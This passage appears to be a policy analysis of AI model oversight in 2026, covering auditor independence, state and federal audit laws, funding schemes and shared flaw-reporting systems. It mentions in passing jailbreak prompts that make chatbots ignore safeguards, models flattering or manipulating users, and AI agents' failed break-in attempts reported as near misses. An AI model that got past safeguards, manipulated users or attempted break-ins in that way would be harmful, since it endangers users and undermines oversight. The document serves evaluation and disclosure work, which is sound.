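A government doesn't need a developer's fees or free tokens, but it may still need the developer's consent. In the United States, testing has relied on voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that allowed the government to work with the companies on research and testing. The institute, part of the Department of Commerce, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

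ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says CAISSI hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since then. The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why.

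In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry, which the administration has largely trusted to regulate itself. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

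The White House may have been involved for longer than that. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that about six months before October, around the time the centre hired and fired its director, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it. The administration also reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two officials. Those two may therefore already have had a say in running the centre when it stopped publishing, but there is no evidence that they ordered the halt or changed a finding.

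For readers, CAISI's lack of published reports is a more immediate problem than whom it reports to. When part of a METR report is redacted, METR can at least tell the public how much is missing. If CAISI finds a serious fault in a model and publishes nothing, nobody outside can know whether the developer fixed it. Putting the centre formally back under the Commerce Department would not solve that unless the centre were also required to publish.

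The centre is also small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request isn't a sign of capture, although OpenAI may prefer voluntary testing by a national body to stricter alternatives.

With around $80 million a year, the British institute can afford more specialists and repeat its tests more often, but money alone doesn't entitle it to see an unreleased model. The institute also helps fund METR, which gives the non-profit income from a source that doesn't sell AI models. If the British government cut the institute's budget, it could weaken both the institute and METR.

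## Rules for AI auditors in 2026: who chooses them and who pays

Besides testing models itself, the US government has asked AI companies to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls the accord "morally binding" and says it leaves room for federal legislation later.

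The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls, and that by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last promise is the weakest, because each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

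The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit and includes nothing about publishing one, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It also brings in the auditors up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. A company might sensibly ask its new auditor to advise on writing those standards, but the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

### Criticism from people who sell audits

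Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, welcomed the accord but said it left a loophole because it does not define which auditors are qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could keep the accord's promise by hiring a demanding auditor, or by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls and agreed to look at only a few of them.

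Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, and undergo independent quality reviews. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. She is not arguing against her commercial interest, as Waratek was when it criticised the OWASP Top 10 draft in 2017. But anyone can check her main point against the accord, and the disclosure rules she proposes would bind her own firm too. Her argument about undercutting is also plausible, because a superficial audit has the advantage of being cheaper if buyers can't tell it from a thorough one.

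### What the laws require

Several states have gone further than the accord. Their laws and the federal proposals often call an approved evaluator an independent verification organization (IVO). The table gives their position as of autumn 2026. The California entries come from the laws themselves, and the others from a survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves or registers auditors? |
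|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency, under rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | The same agency, through a register that opens by January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No; a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | No authority specified |
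| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year, for frontier models | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, twice a year, for very large frontier developers | Commerce Department |

Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be useful. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose which risks to assess, so an IVO could choose risks that are easy to assess. The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

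Illinois is the only state in the table that requires audits. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, and they will assess catastrophic risks. The effect of the independence requirement depends on how officials and courts interpret "financially independent". If the phrase rules out owning shares in a developer but allows an ordinary fee, the auditor will still depend on its client for next year's contract. If it also rules out the fee, someone other than the developer will have to pay for the audit.

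Timing is another weakness. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading laboratories at about two months. A yearly audit would therefore happen about once every six releases, and a twice-yearly audit about once every three.

### California's two laws

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that lets auditors apply to become IVOs. The state agency must consider an applicant's expertise, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may not depend on an assessed company for its operations or management. The company may pay it at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

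That last rule prevents the crudest kind of bias, because an auditor can't earn a bonus for a favourable report. But the law still lets a client that dislikes a report pay the full fee and hire another auditor the next year.

AI companies will also help shape the criteria. The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Vendors also helped write the rules for their own testers at AMTSO, but in California a public agency will decide on the criteria. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to speak for the industry, though the law doesn't limit the industry's share of the seats.

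Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains stricter rules on conduct. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit that only checked compliance with the White House accord would probably not count.

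Registered auditors may not assess systems or controls that they materially helped to design, build or run, or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not look for or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over. Earlier drafts would have banned them from taking such a job for a further 12 months, but the final law dropped the ban, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the client within days.

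The auditor must give the client a report on the audit's findings and limits, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, but it protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct to the state. That protection could matter a great deal when the public can't see the work. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these requirements by following their profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

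The value of an audit in court also affects how eagerly companies will shop for one. Under an early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts hearing injury or property damage suits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have made a certificate from a lenient body worth a lot of money. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so it may create some of the incentive that California removed.

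The federal discussion draft would instead protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so nobody could sue an auditor for carelessness. Small auditors would be safer from legal fights like the one between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike. But the Supreme Court argued in *Hydrolevel* that liability gives an organisation a reason to supervise its people. The draft would remove much of that reason. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

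Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer's support doesn't make a rule bad, but a threshold that high would leave the government unable to respond to most of the problems an auditor might find.

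### Credit ratings before 2008

In California, as in the Common Criteria scheme for security products, a company can choose and pay the officially approved assessor that evaluates it. Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis.

Because banks could shop around for the top rating, many securities backed by risky mortgages received it. Investors could hardly examine every loan, so they relied on the ratings. They learned how poorly the ratings reflected the risk only when the housing market collapsed and the securities lost their value.

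The US government had designated these agencies, but they still had an incentive to please their clients. The designation may even have made investors trust the ratings more. An AI developer's customers are in a similar position to those investors, because they can't inspect the model's training or the company's internal controls and have to rely on someone who has inspected them.

The comparison has limits, because companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, and that system has survived with help from outside inspectors and limits on what else the accountants may sell. The danger is greatest when the client can shop around for an auditor, the auditor depends heavily on the client, and nobody checks the auditor's work.

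### An auditor with five clients

Suppose an AI auditor has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and its annual costs, mostly salaries, are $9 million. If one client leaves, the auditor's revenue falls from $10 million to $8 million, and its $1 million profit becomes a $1 million loss unless it dismisses staff.

Suppose a client has a 10% chance of leaving after a mild report and a 40% chance after a severe one. The severe report raises the auditor's chance of losing $2 million by 30 percentage points, which costs it $600,000 on average. If the client also buys $3 million of advice each year, the average cost rises to $1.5 million, and the auditor's managers can notice this without anyone threatening the auditor.

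A limit on how much revenue may come from any one client would reduce the pressure, but it's hard to apply in such a small market. If an auditor worked only for the accord's six signatories and they all paid the same, each would supply about 17% of its revenue. A limit of 10% would require at least ten clients. A large consultancy could meet the limit easily because it has customers in other industries, but it's also more likely to have other services to sell to the developer it audits.

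### Safeguards that leave the client paying

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer couldn't shop for an auditor willing to accept a narrower job. People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on audits. California's final law imposes that wait only on people who come from the company.

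Kalkar and colleagues endorse a recusal rule for individual evaluators that Stosz and colleagues proposed in 2025. Evaluators should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator with a stake in Google could profit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues also want to ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as US law bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services. In the five-client example, that ban would cut the average cost of a severe report from $1.5 million back to $600,000.

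These measures give the auditor less reason to be lenient but don't show how much it examined. Brundage and colleagues address that with four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, it takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including models that only employees use.

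They describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine its risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

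Labels like these would help with Desai's complaint that two very different audits could satisfy the accord. A company that had paid for a narrow audit could no longer present it as equal to a competitor's deeper one. But auditors have a reason to exaggerate the level of their work, so somebody would have to verify the labels. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, for example after a major change to a model.

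Many of their co-authors work for evaluators that could get more business from compulsory audits. They still acknowledge that it is a problem for auditors to be paid by their clients, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

### A compulsory fund that assigns the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of auditor away from the company. A law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualified as IVOs. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign an IVO to each evaluation and pay that IVO. Neither the companies nor the IVOs could help govern the administrator.

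Qualified IVOs would first submit plans setting out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing the costs of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The company could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it couldn't name a replacement. The IVO would be paid as it completed agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result, or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults could tempt it to exaggerate them.

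In the earlier example, the five companies would pay the same $10 million into the fund, and the administrator would give the auditor five assignments worth $2 million each. A company that received a severe report would still have to pay the next year and couldn't move the work to another auditor. The auditor's average penalty of $600,000 for severity would fall to zero, as long as the administrator didn't prefer mild reports.

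Careless or lenient work would become riskier for the auditor. The oversight body would review the most consequential evaluations and a random sample of the others, and it could pause an IVO's new assignments after serious failures. The auditor would then risk its whole $10 million, compared with the $2 million it risked by annoying one client under the old arrangement.

But the auditor would also have one payer instead of five. If it lost the administrator's favour, it could lose all its revenue, rather than the 20% it used to lose with a client. The fund would remove the companies' influence over the fee only by giving the administrator a great deal of influence, so the administrator's independence would matter more than any single client's does now.

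Parts of this plan already exist in other industries. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't choose another reviewer. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm at the firm's expense, and may choose the reviewer itself. US public companies must pay a fee to the board that oversees their auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The proposed fund would go further than that, and no AI law passed so far includes a similar one.

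The fund's supporters also have an interest in it. Kalkar and her co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a fund that paid evaluators and gave grants for training and new methods could benefit organisations like theirs.

### Cost, scarce experts and political control

Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to pay not only for audits but also for repeat tests, training, new methods, public reporting and its own administration. They would set fees on a sliding scale and limit compulsory evaluation to risky uses. A company might need an IVO if it used a model to screen job applicants, for example, but not if it used the same model to draft emails. That would help the small developers that Desai fears could not afford an expensive audit.

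Even a register of AI auditors costs money to run. In 2025, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an early version of AB 1405 would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law differs from that version and lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If the agency had to recover the original estimate from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small non-profit might have to stop doing audits.

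BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected that a California framework for IVOs was premature while national and international standards were still developing. It had already won significant concessions in August, when amendments removed a planned state commission and the power to set minimum standards, and made clear that no developer had to hire an IVO. BSA's complaint about duplication is reasonable, and SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had for similar rules elsewhere. The argument for waiting is weaker, since the White House wants auditors in place by the end of December and nobody has yet agreed on what they should do.

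Immature evaluation methods are harder to deal with. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A fund can make an auditor more honest about a test's results, but those results won't be informative if the test is poor. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore introduce stricter requirements only as methods improve.

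There are also few qualified people, and many of them have worked for the leading developers or have social or professional ties to their staff. These connections may be a bigger problem than the shortage. METR used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff for 11 weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic. Doing the same twice a year at all six signatories would take about seven people working full time. A full audit would cover many more subjects, but a few dozen experts would probably be enough to start.

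Experts without ties are hard to find. If only two organisations can do a particular audit and one has a conflict of interest, the administrator has to choose the other, and the company can predict this. Stricter recusal rules make the shortage worse until more people enter the field. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators, so the administrator would also have trouble telling which newcomers were competent.

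Political control is the most serious objection to the fund, because whoever appointed the administrator could influence every auditor at once. An administration could steer work towards auditors that reported favourably on American AI, or towards auditors that reported unfavourably on a company it disliked. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license IVOs, and critics already worry about political influence over the department's own AI testing centre.

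Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could be private, like the non-profit that accredits engineering degrees in the United States. Members of the committee that assigned the work would serve fixed terms and follow recusal rules, and an outside auditor would check the fund's accounts each year. They admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and leave the question to further research. A private body would be better protected from a change of government, but if the AI companies appointed its directors, they would regain much of the influence the fund was meant to remove. Published rules for rotating the work would leave less room for favouritism than a fresh decision each time, but whoever controlled the list of qualified auditors could still decide who was included.

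## Which rules carry over to AI evaluation

The people who run a benchmark or an evaluation organization could adopt many of the security bodies' rules immediately, although a compulsory fund for auditors would need a new law. The table lists nine of these rules, each with the case that best tested it.

| Rule | Case that tested it | Result | Where it suits AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person, none for companies | OWASP's current bylaws | Companies lost their votes but can still pay people to join, as in *Allied Tube* | Boards of benchmark bodies; not judgments about a model |
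| Limit on people from one employer | IETF nominating committee | No company can hold more than two of the ten votes | Boards of benchmark bodies, in a stricter form |
| Disclosure and recusal | OWASP Top 10 draft, 2017 | The rules missed the project leaders who had the conflict; OWASP widened them in 2024 | Benchmarks, evaluators and auditors |
| Open call for data | OWASP Top 10, final 2017 list | More than 40 contributors responded | Flaw reports and public benchmarks; secret tests only if people submit privately |
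| Open licence and right to fork | ZAP, and OSVDB's restrictive licence | ZAP's code stays free, but a fork would need paid developers; nobody could legally republish OSVDB | Testing software and retired questions; not secret questions or access to models |
| Several funders | CVE, which has only one | The programme came within hours of losing its contract in 2025 | Benchmarks, evaluators and auditors, though AI has few large payers |
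| Central handling of money | OWASP's foundation | Vendors could not quietly pay a project, but projects struggled to pay wages | Auditors, through a compulsory fund |
| Vendor comment without a veto | AMTSO's testing standard | Readers can see vendors' objections, but only two of eight vendors became participants in one 2026 test | Benchmarks, evaluators and auditors, with a separate rule for secrets |
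| Escalation when a vendor refuses | CVE | A Root can overrule a vendor on a public flaw within days; a private dispute can take over six weeks | Flaw reports; access to models only with legal backing |

### How AI evaluation differs from security work

Few AI companies could pay for evaluation or supply its experts. If the six signatories of the White House accord funded an evaluator equally, the evaluator would lose a sixth of its income when one left, whereas OWASP could lose any one of its exhibitors without serious harm. Having so few companies also weakens limits on each employer's representation. Under the IETF's limit, three companies acting together could still control a majority, and three companies are half of the accord's signatories but a tiny part of the internet industry.

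Developers also decide who may examine an unreleased model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, independent AI evaluation therefore depends on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". Fair voting rules inside an evaluator do not prevent a developer from ending the evaluator's access.

Computing costs keep many volunteers out. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run cost $20, one test of one version would cost $60,000. A volunteer can find a flaw in a web application with an ordinary laptop, but a test like this needs a wealthy funder or free computing from the developer.

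Many tests also have to stay secret, so volunteers can't improve them in public the way they improved the OWASP Top 10. Secrecy hides mistakes from people who might notice them, as FrontierMath showed.

Finally, models change much faster than standards. A laboratory that released a model every two months would release at least 18 between editions of the OWASP Top 10. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the software around it or the way people use it changes. They propose scheduled reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automatic monitoring for things that change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version and use, so a company couldn't advertise a new model with the old model's results.

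### Rules that transfer directly

Disclosure works even when there are few funders, because it only requires people to publish what they already know. It would have revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start, and it would show how many versions of a model a developer had tried on Arena.

Disclosure and recusal rules have to cover everyone who shapes a result. OWASP's rules did not do this in 2017. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by checking its permanent staff for conflicts of interest but not the contractors who write its questions or choose its test settings.

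Letting vendors comment without a veto also transfers well. A developer knows its model best and may spot a wrong setting, such as the one NSS Labs admitted to in its test of CrowdStrike. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a longer procedure, in which the company could respond to the findings by fixing a problem or disputing it in writing. The evaluator would then retest the model and check that the fix hadn't broken anything else. If the two still disagreed on a technical point, a panel of evaluators not involved in the original work would assess it. The record would show any remaining disagreement, much as CVE keeps some contested flaws on its list with a "disputed" tag. This is fairer than AMTSO's standard, under which a tester may sell the right to dispute a result.

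A right to comment doesn't help readers much if the company can also redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment. AI evaluation therefore needs a separate rule on secrets. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. The company would not be allowed to suppress an important finding. The public would still have to trust the oversight body, but the company would no longer be the only reader of the full report.

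### Rules that need changes

A benchmark body could use individual votes to choose its board or decide which subjects to test, but not to decide whether a model had solved a problem, because that depends on evidence. An employer limit would have to cover the developers as a group as well as individually. For example, the body could reserve at least eight of its ten board seats for people who don't work for any AI developer. Developers could still explain how their models work, but they couldn't outvote everyone else even if they all agreed.

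The funding rule needs a similar change. Six AI developers count as several funders, but they may all dislike the same finding. It would be better to include funders with different interests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, investors and insurers should help AI companies fund public assessments of audit quality. Insurers would be especially useful because they lose money if a lenient auditor overlooks a serious risk at a developer they insure.

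Routing payments through a foundation, as OWASP does, would not be enough to keep auditors independent, because a company could still choose its auditor. Under the pooled fund, an administrator both chooses and pays the auditor. The fund also avoids OWASP's trouble with wages, since a compulsory fee could support permanent staff.

An open call for data can work for a secret test if contributors submit their questions privately. The organisers can publish the questions once they retire the test, and outsiders could then look for errors and check whether any questions had favoured anyone, though too late to change the results.

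Escalation is the hardest of these rules to adapt. A CVE Root can find another organisation to assign a number to a flaw, but if a developer refuses access to a model, nobody else can supply it. Kalkar and colleagues look to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms. They must show that they need the data and that the request is proportionate, and the platform may propose another way to meet the request. In the AI version, the evaluator would write down what it needed before testing began. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative before an arbitrator ruled on the dispute.

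Without a law, the arbitrator's decision would only be advice. Until there is one, an evaluator could announce that a developer had refused a request, as NSS Labs did when it listed vendors' products as unverified. That puts some pressure on the developer, but might also make it less willing to cooperate next time.

### Why a fork would not protect an AI evaluator

The right to fork doesn't protect the parts of AI evaluation that are hardest to replace. If METR's critics thought it had become too close to Anthropic, they could copy its published methods and set up a rival. But Anthropic wouldn't have to give the rival access, and the rival would need money for staff and computing.

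An open licence would let a new group continue a benchmark that uses secret questions, but it would also give developers the questions. The plan that might have saved OSVDB would work better. A benchmark body could leave a copy of its questions with a university, which would take over the test if the body closed or sold it. The contract would have to define the conditions for the handover clearly, because the university couldn't publish the questions to settle a dispute without destroying the test.

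Forking still makes sense for the software that runs a test. If an evaluator publishes that software, outsiders can check how it scores answers and run it on other questions.

### Too few experts for the strictest rules

The main objection to strong independence rules is that they exclude the people who know enough to do the work. People who have trained large models know which records are likely to show a problem, and they probably learned this at an AI company. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour strong rules, cite a survey in which participants rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. A team with no ties to the industry might miss a serious fault, and the company could then advertise the clean report as independent.

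The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Disclosure excludes nobody, and a ban on owning shares in the company under test excludes only people who won't sell them. With a one-year wait after leaving a developer, the field loses some expertise for a year. It would lose much more under a permanent ban on former employees, and the benefit of excluding them shrinks as their ties to the company weaken.

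Evaluators can also divide the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest using subcontractors or groups of organisations when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise. For example, a former employee of a developer could explain how a training system works, while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions. Evaluations also need skills that mostly don't require a career at an AI company. Kalkar and colleagues point to interviewing, designing experiments and understanding the setting in which people use the system. They would include disabled people in a team testing how well an AI product serves disabled people.

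Kalkar and colleagues propose identifying capable newcomers with a method from forensic laboratories, which test analysts on cases with known answers. Where possible, the analysts would not know which cases were tests. Newcomers could then prove their ability without having worked for a developer. No such scheme exists yet for AI evaluators, so for now the field has to rely on some people with ties to developers.

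Independence also achieves little if an audit's scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. The article warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

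### The proposal for a shared AI flaw-reporting system

CVE's most useful feature for AI may be that someone can report a flaw once and everyone affected learns of it. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, and discovers that it also works on three other companies' chatbots. She may have to fill in a different form for each company, and some may offer only an email address. If she tells only one company, the others may never hear about it.

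*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields, proposes a solution with three main parts. Longpre and Appel (2025), two of the 34, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The first is a standard flaw report. The researcher names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient decide how urgent the flaw is. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the report should include how often it appears. A report of dangerous advice in 14 of 200 attempts is much more useful to an engineer than a screenshot of one bad reply.

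The second part is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Companies' terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a cautious researcher might think either phrase covers her tests. Longpre and Appel provide legal wording for companies to adopt. They also want companies to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, since existing programmes often cover only security flaws.

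The third part is a coordination centre. A researcher would send it one report, and the centre would pass that report to the companies and agencies it concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency might follow all reports about cybersecurity.

Several competitors and perhaps a public agency could receive the same report of a flaw, so a single company would find it harder to keep it quiet. A vendor would therefore have less control than it has under CVE, which gives it a right of first refusal.

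### What exists in late 2026

The standard report is the most advanced part. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little agreement among them. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect several models.

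They then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form with only six compulsory fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine the later questions. If the report involves abuse material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the user can download the report or have the system send it to developers, security agencies and databases.

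FLARE-AI doesn't need a central database. By default it stores nothing, and the person reporting a flaw chooses who receives the report. Reporters therefore don't have to rely on a central body that might favour vendors, and there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But FLARE-AI also keeps no public list, so users depend on the recipients to publish what they learn.

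OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and one of the paper's authors works for Google. Their participation was probably necessary, since a form that developers ignored would achieve little. Researchers can choose to send their reports to an independent database as well as to the company, which limits the risk from developers' involvement. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but the paper doesn't measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, so it is still uncertain how well the system works in practice.

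A second project would collect incidents from companies instead of reports from outsiders. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations started by the chip company NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that members would confidentially share incidents and near misses, and that SAFE could publish tests and guidance based on them. Reports of near misses are valuable because companies seldom announce their agents' failed break-in attempts.

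Under SAFE's draft principles, no single vendor can control its findings. That rule is sensible for a group that one vendor started, but it doesn't stop several vendors from agreeing to keep a finding confidential. According to *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the alliance moved to the foundation in September, which gives it a host other than NVIDIA. After the move, SAFE was still open for comments on the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page.

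CVE has also begun to work more closely with AI companies. In the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies would assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find in other people's software. A human must validate the findings, and a company may not assign an ID to a flaw in the product of a vendor that is itself a CNA. The pilot does not create a way to report flaws in the AI models themselves.

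Some evaluators have written their own disclosure rules. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, the non-profit evaluator Transluce generally gives a developer up to 60 days to deal with a security vulnerability before making it public. For flaws in a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case whether to warn the company first. Advance warning helps if the company can fix the flaw quickly, but if nobody knows how to fix it, delay only keeps consumers from choosing a safer product.

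### Legal protection for researchers

AI researchers have had less protection than people who look for ordinary software flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. By contrast, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

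In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that covers both AI safety and conventional security problems. Organisations that adopt it give researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers still have to check whether the company they are testing has adopted it, and companies with a record of ignoring or threatening researchers have the least reason to do so.

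Under its policy, Transluce may withhold advance notice of a flaw from a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. The developer would then learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else, which gives it a small incentive to change these practices. This works best for an evaluator that gets enough publicity to embarrass the company.

Disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of them already enacted, and found that none includes a safe harbour for authorised security work that uses an AI model (*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026). None of the bills makes researchers liable, and they define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But Disclose.io infers that developers may block legitimate security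 work because the bills require them to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

That concern is about researchers who use a model to test something else, not those who test the model itself. Connecticut's law might still help both, because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. A safe harbour would go further by barring the developer from treating such a test as misuse. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours that protect only people who follow established good practice. This condition would make it harder for an attacker to claim to be a researcher.

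### Why an AI flaw is harder to define

CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage its security. But many AI flaws involve no attacker. A chatbot that encourages a patient to stop taking her medicine, for example, may be working as its engineers built it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues therefore define a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

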